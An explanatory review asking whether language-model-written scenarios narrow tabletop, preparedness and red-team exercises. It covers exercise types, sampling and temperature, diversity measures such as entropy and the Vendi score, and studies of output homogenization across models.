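# Does using language models to write scenarios narrow red-team and preparedness exercises?

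## Exercises, red teams and the scenarios they run on

A preparedness exercise is a rehearsal for an emergency. A city, hospital, bank or software company invents an incident, called the scenario, has its staff respond to it, and notes where plans, equipment or people fall short. A planner, consultant or committee used to write the scenario, but planners can now give the job to a large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text how to produce more of it. Similar programs write attacks for testing software, including other AI models. Models asked the same open question many times tend to give similar answers. If this holds for scenarios too, an organisation could run many exercises but rehearse only a few kinds of incident.

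### Who runs exercises, and what kinds there are

In a tabletop exercise, a team talks through its response to an invented incident without actually moving ambulances or restoring servers. *Exercise Descriptions*, a course page from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), describes a basic form, in which the scenario stays fixed while players work through a list of problems, and a more advanced form, in which new messages change the scenario as play goes on. Such a message is called an inject, and might be an email from a journalist or a report of stolen data. Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues (2024), in *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises*, screened 140 papers and reviewed 14 closely. Most of the exercises they could reconstruct consisted of a series of injects that the players had not seen beforehand. The exercises had between 20 and 108 trainees and lasted from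 several hours to a few days.

A drill is more physical and has a narrower focus. FEMA describes it as a supervised activity that checks one function in one organisation, such as an evacuation. A full-scale exercise brings in several agencies with real people and equipment. In practice the labels overlap. *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* (Mahdi, Jafri and colleagues, 2023) covers 29 studies and labels one of them, a vertical evacuation in New York, both a drill and a full-scale exercise. An Italian hospital practised for a gas station explosion with 61 casualties, and volunteers in Rwanda rehearsed for a capsized boat and a plane crash.

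Governments run many of these events. In a Federal Register notice (2026), FEMA expects 253 state, local and tribal governments to file 471 sets of exercise paperwork, which would take about 14,000 hours of work a year. Some FEMA grants require this paperwork. NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia has run Locked Shields since 2010, and the EU's cybersecurity agency has run Cyber Europe since the same year. Commercial firms sell tabletop exercises to companies.

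A red team attacks a system or plan on its owner's behalf to find the weaknesses. NIST's *red team*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, covers people with permission to imitate an adversary's attack on an organisation. The University at Albany (2019) defines red teaming more broadly, to include any simulation of an adversary's decisions or behaviour that serves to improve defences, so a red team may work entirely on paper. AI developers use the term for people, and increasingly for models, that try to get an AI system to do something it should refuse. Narrow imagination is an old problem in red teaming, and the Albany glossary lists one form of it, "mirror-imaging", in which an analyst wrongly assumes that an adversary shares the analyst's values and way of deciding.

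The EU's rules for red-team tests at large financial firms, published on EUR-Lex, require the firm to hire an outside threat intelligence provider, who studies the likely attackers and develops scenarios to match. The provider's team must have a manager with at least five years' experience in the field. The firm's own defenders, the blue team, do not know that the test is under way. Article 10 of the regulation (Springlex, 2025) requires the person in charge at the firm to select at least three scenarios, and with so few, the choice matters a good deal.

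### What a scenario settles in advance

Under FEMA's doctrine, the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), planners use risk assessments, earlier exercises and their leaders' priorities to decide what to test, then pick a scenario that will test it. An exercise can expose only the weaknesses its scenario tests. In one sample objective, the staff of a fictional Central City must send out a public alert about a hazardous spill within 15 minutes of hearing of it. An exercise on that objective may expose a slow chain of approval or an alert system that nobody on the night shift can operate. It will not reveal that the city's backups are useless after a ransomware attack, because nobody in the exercise tries to restore one.

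The link between a scenario's plot and the weaknesses it tests is looser than this suggests, though. A chemical spill and a flood both call for a public alert, so two scenarios with very different plots may test the same thing. Two ransomware scenarios may test different things if one locks the payroll system and the other locks the intensive care unit. The scenario also only sets an upper limit on what an exercise can find, and players often find much less. *Using LLMs for Tabletop Exercises within the Security Domain* (Hays and White, 2024) describes a team that never sweeps its network and so never learns that the attacker has a second way of staying in.

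Variety therefore has to be judged across the scenario set, meaning all the scenarios an organisation considers or runs. Even an excellent phishing scenario (an attack that begins with a deceptive email) adds much less if the other eleven scenarios in the set are also phishing scenarios.

### How a language model writes a scenario

A language model writes one token at a time, which may be a word or part of one. It uses the planner's request and the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again. This random choice, called sampling, is why the same request can produce different scenarios on different runs.

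Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the pick. If $p_i$ is the model's probability for word $i$, then at temperature $T$ the software uses

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

At $T = 1$ nothing changes. Below 1 the likely words gain at the expense of the rest, and as $T$ approaches zero the software takes the likeliest word every time. Suppose the text so far is "The incident begins when an employee", and that only four words can follow. With invented figures:

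| Next word | $T = 0.5$ | $T = 1$ | $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| clicks | 91.3% | 70% | 49.0% |
| reports | 7.5% | 20% | 26.2% |
| loses | 1.2% | 8% | 16.6% |
| resigns | 0.07% | 2% | 8.3% |

The probability of each word a language model writes depends on the words before it, so an early word can decide the whole plot. If the model writes that an employee "clicks", the story will probably be about phishing, whereas "resigns" probably leads to one about theft by an insider.

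A planner can get more varied scenarios by raising the model's temperature, but only up to a point. A high temperature also makes nonsensical words more likely, and past some setting the text becomes incoherent. It can also change the wording without changing the plot. For example, three scenarios in which an employee "clicks", "opens" or "taps" a phishing link all describe the same attack.

A model first learns its probabilities from raw text. Developers then train it again to follow instructions and give answers people prefer, a stage called post-training. Nearly any model a planner would use has been through it. Post-training also limits what temperature can do, because it changes the probabilities before temperature is applied. If it has pushed "clicks" from 70% to 99%, sampling at $T = 1$ will not restore the original spread.

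### Mode collapse and homogenization

Mode collapse occurs when a model concentrates on a few likely outputs even though many would be acceptable. (In statistics, the mode is the most common value.) Giving the same answer to an arithmetic problem every time isn't mode collapse, because only one answer is correct, whereas a request for a hospital emergency has thousands of good answers. A lopsided set of scenarios isn't always a fault either. If most real intrusions at a company begin with phishing, a set made up mostly of phishing scenarios fairly represents its risks. Planners usually want some rare cases too, since staff have had the least practice with those.

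Homogenization is the wider term for growing similarity among outputs, whether they come from one model, several models or the people who use them. Evidence of it at one of these three levels is not evidence of it at the others.

One language model may repeat the same few plots, which is how a single user would see mode collapse. For example, a planner who asks for twenty scenarios might get only five plots, each used four times with different names and places.

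Different companies' models may produce similar scenarios. If they do, a planner who tries a second model to get beyond the five plots will get much the same five, so a second subscription won't add much variety.

Organisations may end up with similar exercises. Suppose every hospital in a region runs the same twenty scenarios, all quite different from one another. Each hospital's set would look varied, but none of the hospitals would have rehearsed for a threat missing from the twenty. This can happen even if a model never repeats itself, and it could also happen without a model if the hospitals all worked from one printed exercise package.

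### Three claims to test

Whether model-written scenarios narrow an exercise programme depends on three claims, each of which could be true without the next:

1. Sets of scenarios written by models are less varied than whatever the organisation would have used instead.
2. Exercise designers pass that narrowness on to the exercises people take part in.
3. Organisations that run narrower exercises are less prepared when something happens.

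Whether language models narrow exercises depends on what their scenarios are compared with, and human planners' scenarios are not especially varied by default. Vykopal and colleagues note that Locked Shields and Cyber Europe both build on a background story that resembles a recent real crisis or attack campaign. This is sensible for realism, but it also ties the exercises to recent events.

Whether designers pass a model's narrowness on to an exercise depends on how much they leave to the model. In a sample prompt from Hays and White, the user chooses the target (a large university), the attack (phishing, together with a flood of login-approval requests) and the roles, while ChatGPT supplies the details and moderates. A model's bias toward certain threats can do little harm there, because the user has already chosen the threat. A planner who types "give me ten scenarios" and runs the first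 three is much more exposed. Planners who edit, reject and combine the model's suggestions fall in between, and their exposure depends on their own choices as much as on the model.

The claim about preparedness has the least evidence behind it, and this gap existed before language models. Of the 14 papers that Vykopal and colleagues reviewed, six dealt with the evaluation of the exercise itself, and none of the six reported a specific qualitative or quantitative research method. The disaster studies reviewed by Mahdi and colleagues relied mostly on questionnaires, debriefings and tests after the exercise. These record what participants thought or learned, not how they would cope with an incident that no scenario had described, and the reviewers call for more rigorous evaluation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by over 100 experts, lists simulations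 among the ways a society might prepare for harm from AI, and finds little concrete evidence on how well any of the listed measures work for that purpose. If nobody has established how much exercises help, it is even harder to say how much more a varied set helps than a narrow one. The remaining argument, drawn from the example of Central City's backups, is that a weakness no scenario tests stays hidden until a real incident exposes it. That seems right, but it doesn't show how large the effect is.

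### The case for a cheap generator

Hays and White make a respectable case for the opposing view. When an outside firm charges $30,000 to $50,000 to run a security tabletop, many companies hold one twice a year or less. With a language model, a single engineer can run a small one every week on the system he or she looks after. On this view, fifty model-written scenarios should be compared with the one or two that the budget would otherwise allow, and even if the fifty are rather similar, they may cover more kinds of trouble than two carefully made ones.

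Running more scenarios can make up for mild narrowing, but not for severe narrowing. If each scenario has probability $p$ of being an insider story, the chance of at least one in $n$ independent scenarios is $1 - (1 - p)^n$. With the invented 2% from the table above, two scenarios a year give a 4% chance of including an insider, and fifty-two give 65%. At the sharpened figure of 0.07%, fifty-two scenarios give slightly less than 4%, about the same as two from the wider generator. Human planners also don't have to choose scenarios at random, and one who has read the risk assessment can schedule an insider scenario deliberately.

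## How the variety of a scenario set is measured

Suppose a hospital asks a language model for twelve tabletop scenarios and gets eight about ransomware, two about phishing, one about a dishonest insider and one about a power failure. A second model writes three of each. Most people would call the second set more varied, but researchers' measures of variety don't all agree, and one of them ranks the first set higher.

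"Varied" has several meanings. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (van Dam, 2019) separates the number of types in a collection, how evenly the items fall across those types, and how much the types differ from one another. The hospital's two sets contain the same four types and differ only in evenness, so they are called "the lopsided set" and "the even set" here.

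### Coverage, and why rare hazards go missing

Many organisations keep a risk register, a list of the hazards they have decided to prepare for. Coverage is the share of that list that a scenario set touches at least once:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{listed hazards with at least one scenario}}{\text{all listed hazards}}.$$

If the hospital's register lists ten hazards, the lopsided set and the even set both score 40%, because each covers four hazards and one scenario on a hazard counts as much as eight. The score also depends on which hazards the register lists and how it groups them. A hazard that nobody thought to list can't lower the score. If the register merged ransomware and phishing into "cyber attack", the same scenarios would cover three hazards out of nine, and both sets would drop to 33%.

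Twelve scenarios will usually leave gaps even if the generator has no bias. If each scenario has probability $p$ of featuring a hazard, $n$ independent scenarios all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$, as in the earlier insider example. For twelve scenarios, this is $0.9^{12}$, or about 0.28, when $p$ is 10%, and $0.99^{12}$, or about 0.89, when $p$ is 1%. A model that gave all ten hazards an equal 10% would therefore cover about seven of them in a typical set of twelve. The hospital's 40% is low even compared with this 70%, which is a fairer benchmark than 100%.

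By the same formula, narrowing affects coverage of rarer hazards most. If a model's share for ransomware falls from two thirds to one third, a set of twelve scenarios will still include ransomware more than 99% of the time. If the share for a rarer hazard falls from 10% to 5%, the chance of missing it rises from 28% to 54%. Adding scenarios reduces that chance slowly. For a 95% chance of at least one scenario on a hazard, the hospital needs 29 scenarios if the hazard's share is 10% and 299 if it is 1%.

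These figures apply to scenarios generated in separate requests. When a planner asks for twelve scenarios in one list, the model writes each one with the earlier ones in its input, which may lead it to avoid repeating them or to keep following the same pattern.

### Entropy and the effective number of types

Shannon entropy is a standard way to put a number on evenness. If $p_i$ is the share of scenarios that belong to type $i$, then

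$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

Entropy is zero when every scenario has the same type, and it is highest when all types are equally common. The hospital's sets work out as follows:

| Type | Lopsided set: count | $p$ | $-p\ln p$ | Even set: count | $p$ | $-p\ln p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | 8 | 0.667 | 0.270 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.347 |
| Phishing | 2 | 0.167 | 0.299 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.347 |
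| Insider | 1 | 0.083 | 0.207 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.347 |
| Power failure | 1 | 0.083 | 0.207 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.347 |
| Entropy $H$ | | | 0.983 | | | 1.386 |

The exponential of entropy, $D = e^H$, is easier for a hospital planner to interpret than entropy itself, because it gives the number of equally common hazard types that would have the same entropy. The even set has $e^{1.386} = 4$ effective types, and the lopsided set has $e^{0.983}$, about 2.7.

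The exponential also reflects growth in a set better than entropy does. Suppose the hospital adds twelve scenarios to the even set, three on each of four new hazards. The number of types doubles, and so does the effective number, from 4 to 8, but entropy rises only by half, from 1.386 to 2.079. Ecologists call this doubling the replication principle. *The Hill numbers synthesize and generalize measures of trait polygenicity* (2026), a genetics paper, also notes that entropy fails the principle and its exponential satisfies it.

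The effective number belongs to a family known as Hill numbers,

$$D_q = \Big(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)},$$

in which $q$ sets how much the rare types count. At $q = 0$ the formula just counts types, so both sets score 4. As $q$ approaches 1 it becomes $e^H$. At $q = 2$ common types dominate, and the lopsided set falls to 2.1. Anyone who reports an effective number should therefore say which order they used. Here it is always $q = 1$.

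Even at $q = 1$, the effective number can barely change when a rare hazard disappears. If nine hazards each make up 11% of a very large set and a tenth makes up 1%, the effective number is 9.3. Removing the tenth hazard and sharing its 1% among the others lowers the effective number to 9.0, a loss of about 3%, while coverage falls from 100% to 90%. It makes sense to report both measures, because coverage doesn't show how unevenly the scenarios are spread across hazards.

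The ecology paper *How does variation in total and relative abundance contribute to gradients of species diversity?* points out that Hill numbers of order below 2 come out too low when researchers compute them from a sample, which is a problem for small sets. Twelve scenarios from a generator that produces ten hazards with equal probability will usually score well under the true value of ten. It is therefore reasonable to compare two sets of twelve, but not twelve model-written scenarios with sixty from an archive.

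### Distances between texts

To compute an effective number, someone has to sort the scenarios into types. Researchers with thousands of texts often avoid that work by using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a program computes from a text in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual distance between texts $i$ and $j$ is one minus the cosine of the angle between their lists, $d_{ij} = 1 - \cos(e_i, e_j)$, and mean pairwise distance averages it over every pair:

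$$\bar d = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} d_{ij}.$$

An idealised embedding would put scenarios of the same type at distance 0 and scenarios of different types at distance 1. Twelve scenarios make 66 pairs. In the lopsided set, 29 pairs match in type (28 ransomware pairs and one phishing pair), so the mean distance is $37/66$, or 0.56. In the even set, only 12 pairs match, so the mean is $54/66$, or 0.82, which correctly ranks the even set as more varied.

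A set of scenarios can have a high mean distance between pairs but little variety. *Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) illustrates the problem with sixteen points in a square with sides of length 1. Putting four points on each corner gives a mean distance of 0.91, the highest possible, while spreading the points evenly over the square gives only 0.71. Similarly, if a model writes one ransomware plot and one power-failure plot, at distance 1 from each other, a set with six copies of each has a mean distance of 0.55. A set of twelve different plots, each at distance 0.5 from all the others, scores lower, at 0.50.

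Researchers nevertheless often use mean pairwise distance, and it underlies attack diversity retention, the ratio of an attacker model's distance after training to its distance before. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested it and twenty other embedding measures in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. They built series of five datasets, each with 10,000 items, and varied one property in each series: the number of types, their evenness or the distance between them. They then checked whether each measure ranked the five datasets correctly. Mean pairwise distance did well on artificial points, but on sentences from Wikipedia its average correlation with the correct order fell to about half, and they advise against using it. Graph Entropy, which summarises a network built from the embeddings, did best overall, and they recommend the Vendi score, described below, as the next choice.

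It is uncertain how far this advice applies to exercises. The test used single sentences, in sets hundreds of times larger than a planner's, while a tabletop scenario runs to paragraphs or pages. Some results also changed with the embedding model. With one alternative, mean pairwise distance became a reasonable guide to both evenness and the number of types. But the two-plots-against-twelve problem comes from the arithmetic, so no embedding model will fix it.

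A simpler check is the near-duplicate share, the fraction of scenarios that have at least one close copy in the set:

$$\text{near-duplicate share} = \frac{1}{n}\,\Big|\{\, i : \min_{j \neq i} d_{ij} < t \,\}\Big|.$$

Someone has to choose the threshold $t$. Only scenarios that are identical except for the names count as copies if it is very strict, and all scenarios do if it is very loose. Mironov and Prokhorenkova find the same difficulty with a related measure that counts how many items lie more than $t$ apart. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (2026) avoids the threshold by averaging each item's distance to its nearest neighbour.

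The near-duplicate share is useful for finding copies to delete, but it is a poor way to rank sets by variety. It wrongly rates the hospital's lopsided set as more varied than the even one. If the threshold is loose enough that any two scenarios of one type count as copies, the share in the lopsided set is 10 out of 12, or 83%, because the insider and power-failure scenarios are each the only one of their type. In the even set, every scenario has two others of its type, so the share is 100%. Averaging nearest-neighbour distances gives the same wrong order.

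### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, combine the effective number with similarities between texts. The calculation starts from a table $K$ that gives the similarity of every pair of scenarios, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. Dividing the table by $n$ and computing its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ yields a list of numbers that add up to 1. Roughly, a clump of similar scenarios produces one large eigenvalue, and a scenario unlike the rest produces a small one of its own. The score then treats the eigenvalues as if they were shares of types:

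$$VS = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big).$$

If scenarios of the same type have similarity 1 and all others 0, the lopsided set's non-zero eigenvalues are 8/12, 2/12, 1/12 and 1/12. These are the shares of the four types, so the set's Vendi score is 2.7. The even set's score is 4. The Vendi score can also account for partial similarity between types. Ransomware often arrives through a phishing email, so a planner might set the similarity of those two types at 0.5. The scores then fall to 2.5 and 3.7. The Vendi score also works in the case where the average failed. A set of two plots, each copied six times, scores 2, and a set of twelve plots that are all half alike scores 6.

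Friedman and Dieng found a real case of this kind among programs that generate molecules. One program ranked among the most varied by average distance, but it ranked last by Vendi score because it had produced clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules. They also compared two image generators that each produced all 1,000 kinds of image in their training data. Both therefore had perfect coverage, but their Vendi scores were 747 and 867, compared with 944 for the training data.

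The score's accuracy depends on the similarities used to compute it. Suppose an embedding is so sensitive to phrasing that two ransomware scenarios with the same plot get a similarity of only 0.5, and that the same is true of every other type. The lopsided set's Vendi score then rises from 2.7 to 8.2, and the even set's from 4 to 9.5. A planner would conclude that the first model had supplied eight distinct scenarios.

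Friedman and Dieng warn that random noise also gets a high score, so they recommend using the score alongside a measure of quality. Exercise planners can judge quality by the criteria in the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program HSEEP Training Course* (2024), which calls for scenarios that are risk-based, realistic and challenging. Adding a volcanic eruption to a hospital's scenario set would increase its variety, but the scenario would not be risk-based if there were no volcano within a thousand miles.

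The Vendi score can also fall when one item moves further from the rest. Mironov and Prokhorenkova give an example with three points on a circle in which moving one point away from the other two lowers the score from 1.941 to 1.916. They propose three requirements for any measure of variety: it should rise when any distance grows, it should always be lower for a set with a duplicate than for the same set with a non-duplicate in its place, and it should not jump when distances change slightly. None of the existing measures they examined meets all three. They constructed two that do, but both take too long to compute to be practical.

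### Different wording is not a different threat

All the embedding measures depend on what the embedding picks up. *emb-diversity* (2026), which presents a software package from Su's group, compares about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. With an embedding meant to capture meaning, the mean pairwise distance was 0.825 for people's essays and 0.824 for models' essays. With one meant to capture style, it was 0.348 for people's and 0.089 for models', so the models' essays appear clearly less varied only when the second embedding is used.

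The variety of words is no better as a measure of the variety of meanings, because a model can express the same idea in different words. Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024), in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, scored the output of six models on five writing tasks and found a correlation of −0.14 between the two.

The closest parallel to the exercise problem comes from mathematics. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 80 pairs of correct solutions and had people judge whether the two solutions in each pair used the same approach. They compared these judgements with two common distance measures, one computed from word pairs and one from embeddings. Light rewording, such as rearranging an equation, was enough to make solutions with the same approach measure as further apart than solutions with different approaches. Shared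 text also made solutions with different approaches measure as too similar. Solutions to the same problem typically had about 61% of their words in common, because they restated the question and set out the answer in the same way. Where this overlap was high, the measures were much worse at telling approaches apart.

Tabletop scenarios seem prone to both errors. The standard material they share (a list of roles, a timeline, discussion questions) could hide a real difference in the threat. A language model can also easily change the name of the hospital, the day of the week and the job of whoever opens the attachment without changing the threat. Attack prompts have a further complication because their embeddings also depend on what the attacker is asking for.

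Lee and colleagues found that the existing measures could distinguish a set with one approach from a set with two, but were much worse at distinguishing two from three, or three from four. If the same holds for scenarios, an embedding score may reveal that a model writes only ransomware scenarios but be of little help in choosing between two fairly mixed sets. Giving a language model a definition of "different approach" and having it sort the solutions into groups worked better. Its groupings matched the human labels 85% of the time, while the people agreed with each other 80% of the time.

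### What counts as different in an exercise

Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, argue that variety can be defined only in relation to a task. They count two answers as different if a user would find them meaningfully different, which depends on what the user asked for. Solutions to a maths problem should differ in method but reach the same result. Stories should differ in such things as plot or genre, and pieces of advice in point of view. They sort requests into eight types on this basis.

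To check the idea, eleven people marked 105 pairs of chatbot answers as the same or different, without seeing the eight types. Language models given the right definition judged the same pairs, and their judgments correlated with the majority view at 0.90 to 0.94. The correlation was 0.78 for embedding distance, 0.63 for vocabulary, and 0.60 for a NoveltyBench classifier that *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes as trained on human labels to predict whether two outputs are functionally equivalent.

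The evidence is weaker for creative writing, the kind of writing that most resembles a scenario. The three judges scored 0.67, 0.74 and 0.87 on it, and embedding distance scored 0.79. These figures are rough because each type had only fifteen pairs, but they give little reason to think a model judge will reliably sort stories. The argument for defining the task first also applies when a person does the sorting, and a planner with twelve scenarios can sort them by hand.

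An exercise doesn't fit any of the eight types well. For a planner, two scenarios differ if they test different decisions, resources or weaknesses. A spill and a flood that both call for a public alert are therefore much the same test, even though their stories differ. Planners often have labels for these differences already, since those who follow FEMA's programme align each exercise's objectives with the capabilities that evaluators will assess.

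Relabelling the hospital's scenarios in this way can turn the comparison around. Suppose that the lopsided set's eight ransomware scenarios attack different parts of the hospital, while every cyber scenario in the even set ends in the same argument about disconnecting the network:

| What the scenario tests | Lopsided set | Even set |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring records from backups | 2 | 0 |
| Treating patients from paper charts | 2 | 0 |
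| Deciding whether to pay a ransom | 2 | 0 |
| Informing patients and the press | 2 | 0 |
| Reporting a suspicious email | 2 | 0 |
| Cancelling an employee's access | 1 | 0 |
| Running on generators | 1 | 3 |
| Deciding whether to disconnect the network | 0 | 9 |
| Effective number of types | 6.7 | 1.8 |

The formula and the scenarios are the same as before. The even set scores higher when scenarios are grouped by hazard, 4 to 2.7, but much lower when they are grouped by what the staff have to do. A hospital that cares about both kinds of variety should compute both scores.

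Comparing scenarios two at a time can mislead when each tests several things, as most do. In an example adapted from van Dam's, which is about industries and the occupations they employ, two sets each contain three scenarios, and each scenario tests three functions. In the first set, all three scenarios test the public alert and each adds two functions of its own, for seven in total. In the second, each pair of scenarios shares a different function and each scenario adds one of its own, for six in total. Any two scenarios share one function out of five in both sets, so every measure that starts from pairwise similarities, including the Vendi score, gives the two sets the same result. Listing the functions that the whole set tests avoids this problem.

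### When sameness is wanted

Some parts of a scenario should not vary. In *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, Dhingra (2026) sorts requests to language models by purpose and judges whether variation is good or bad for each. When people want ideas, variation is welcome ("magic"). When they want facts, variation means some answers are wrong ("madness"). When safety is at stake, a model should behave the same way however someone phrases the request ("heaven"). When a model portrays people, sameness erases groups or reduces them to stereotypes ("sin").

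A single request can have several of these purposes. Dhingra's example is a patient who asks how to manage severe chronic pain. The answer should offer a range of treatments, but it must keep the facts about drug interactions fixed and never include dangerous doses.

Similarly, a hospital that requests twelve scenarios wants the incidents and weaknesses to vary, but it wants the same generator capacity and the same legal deadline for reporting a data breach in all twelve, and no working attack code in any of them. If every dishonest insider is a foreign contractor, the staff will also be rehearsing a prejudice against foreign contractors. Dhingra's framework identifies such conflicts but gives no rule for settling them, and it leaves the choice of measure open.

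Inconsistencies between scenarios may be another reason to be wary of scores computed from whole texts. If a model gives the same hospital two generators in one scenario and five in the next, the mistake makes the two texts less similar, so the set may score as slightly more varied.

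## The same open-ended questions put to many models

The evidence that language models repeat themselves comes mostly from requests for slogans, metaphors and short stories, not emergency scenarios. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and reported heavy repetition within each model and between models. The paper won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference (University of Washington's Allen School, 2026). It has since drawn a detailed rebuttal, which accepts much of the data but disputes what the data show.

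### What *Artificial Hivemind* measured

Jiang and colleagues took 37,426 short English user queries to GPT-4 from a public collection of chatbot conversations. They used GPT-4o to pick out the 26,070 that allowed many good answers. Of these, 58% ask for creative content, 22% pose a hypothetical scenario and 15% ask for ideas (a query can have several labels). The last two kinds are closest to what an exercise planner would type.

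For the main experiment, the team had each model answer 100 of the queries 50 times each. They turned the answers into embeddings to measure the average similarity between pairs. The main paper gives detailed results for 25 models. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same query had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers paired at random from the whole pool, mostly to unrelated queries, scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

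Different companies' models also gave similar answers. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrases "sleek, without compromising" and "with bold, eye-catching" when asked to describe a line of iPhone cases. In another test, the team took the 50 most similar answers to each query and counted how many models had written them. The average was about eight, and it would have been one if the models had nothing in common.

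Jiang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9, settings that exclude unlikely words even though they describe their sampling as "maximally aggressive". With a top-p of 0.9, the software keeps only the most likely words that together reach 90% of the probability at each step and discards the rest. In the earlier example of a scenario that begins "when an employee", "clicks" (70%) and "reports" (20%) reach 90%, so the software would never pick "loses" or "resigns" and the insider story could not occur. A planner who wants rare scenarios should check this setting before blaming the model. The team also tried min-p, a sampler designed for variety, at a temperature of 2, and 61.2% of pairs still scored above 0.8.

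The other half of the paper is about the programs that grade answers. During post-training, developers often use reward models, which predict how much people will like an answer, and they also use language models as judges. The team collected 31,250 human judgements, 25 for each item, and compared them with the scores of 56 language models, six reward models and four judges. The scores matched people's average ratings less well where answers were of similar quality or where people disagreed. Jiang and colleagues worry that a reward model will give different scores to two answers people like equally, and that training will then favour one of them.

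That is plausible, but some of the mismatch comes from how the team selected the answers. When answers are about equally good, graders have little difference in quality to detect, so even a fairly accurate grader will show a weaker correlation. The team also didn't train a model on these scores to see whether its answers became less varied.

### How similar two different ideas look

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object mainly to the comparison with random pairs. Two answers to the same question share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, whoever writes them, so they will score as far more similar than a religious blurb paired with a paragraph on atmospheric oxygen. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* acknowledges that the random pairs only give a sense of scale and are not a matched baseline.

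Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured how similar answers to the same prompt are when they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They used Jiang and colleagues' data and separated the ideas in two ways, by clustering the embeddings and by having a language model label each answer. The typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues reported 61.2% for all pairs, which is two to three times as high, so the original effect shrinks but doesn't disappear.

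The two teams also disagree about the paper's best-known example. Jiang and colleagues plotted 1,250 metaphors about time and saw two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors from 15 newer models and had Claude Fable 5 label what each compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and a weaver in 13.6%, with 37 different comparisons in all. In data from 43 of the original models, the shares were 90.2% and 3.3%. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared each model's answers with one another, time was the least varied of twelve topics, which made it an unusually favourable example.

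Even with this correction, the set of answers is still narrow for a planner's purposes, because one answer dominates and the others are rare. Of the 750 answers, 132 listed several metaphors, and 26 of the 37 comparisons appeared only in those lists. Among answers that gave a single metaphor, the effective number of types was 1.86. A planner who asks for one scenario in each of twelve separate requests may therefore see less of a model's range than one who asks for a list, though five of the 15 models wrote most of the lists.

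Neither team knows how varied people's answers to these prompts would be. "Time is a river" is an ancient metaphor, and people might choose it nearly as often as the models do. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small online pilot to find out, but discarded it because they suspected that most of the participants had used a language model.

### Stories by models and by people

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal and Hatzel, 2026) does include a human comparison. The two University of Hamburg researchers took 44 story prompts from a Reddit forum for amateur writers, with two human stories for each. The stories had at least 100 upvotes, and the two in each pair were posted within 15 minutes of each other, so either writer is unlikely to have copied the other. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, then wrote two stories for each prompt.

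Deciding how similar two stories are is hard, so the researchers used comparisons. A judge is given a reference story and two others written for the same prompt, and picks the one whose narrative is closer to the reference. Paid readers judged 100 of these triplets. A program that compared embeddings of each story's themes, actions and outcomes agreed with the readers 82% of the time, and the researchers then used it to judge 53,240 triplets.

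When one of the two candidates came from the same model as the reference, the program usually picked it, and for most of the larger models it did so 80% to 90% of the time. When the reference was a human story, it picked the other human story only 30.8% of the time. This comparison is a little unfair, because the two human stories were written by different people. But readers also found a model's story closer to a different model's story than to a human one in 91% of judgements.

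The 30.8% suggests that models write close to the average story. Imagine human stories as points around the edge of a circle and model stories as a clump at the centre. Each point on the edge is closer to the centre than to two thirds of the other points on the edge, so a second human story would be the closer match about one time in three. A shared house style might explain why model stories resemble each other, but it can't explain the 30.8%, because a human story should then resemble another human story more than a model's.

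The four largest models fit this picture best. In a test with only their stories and human ones, a GPT-5 judge chose the second human story in 6.8% of the judgements it was most confident about. Against a small model's stories, it chose the second human story half the time, because the small model's stories were not like human ones at all. If large models write scenarios in the same way, a reviewer who reads them one at a time will find each one typical and miss what the set lacks.

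Neither changing the temperature nor instructing models to be different made their output much more varied. Thennal and Hatzel tested three training stages of one small model at temperatures from 0.2 to 1, but no higher. Only the output from the earliest stage, before training on preferences, became noticeably more varied. They also had models write in turn, showed each one all the earlier stories, and told it to write something as different as possible. Each model repeated itself less, but the models' stories remained much more alike than the human ones. A smaller program that had agreed with readers 77% of the time judged the results of both tests.

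*We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) also found that models' answers to standard creativity tests resembled each other more than people's did.

### Whether newer models differ

Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, found that newer models from different companies give more similar answers than older ones did. They tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, including Claude Fable 5, on the 100 queries from *Artificial Hivemind* and on the Alternate Uses Task, a psychological test that asks for unusual uses of an everyday object such as a shoe. They sorted the models into nine groups by release date and, within each group, measured the distance between answers from different companies' models.

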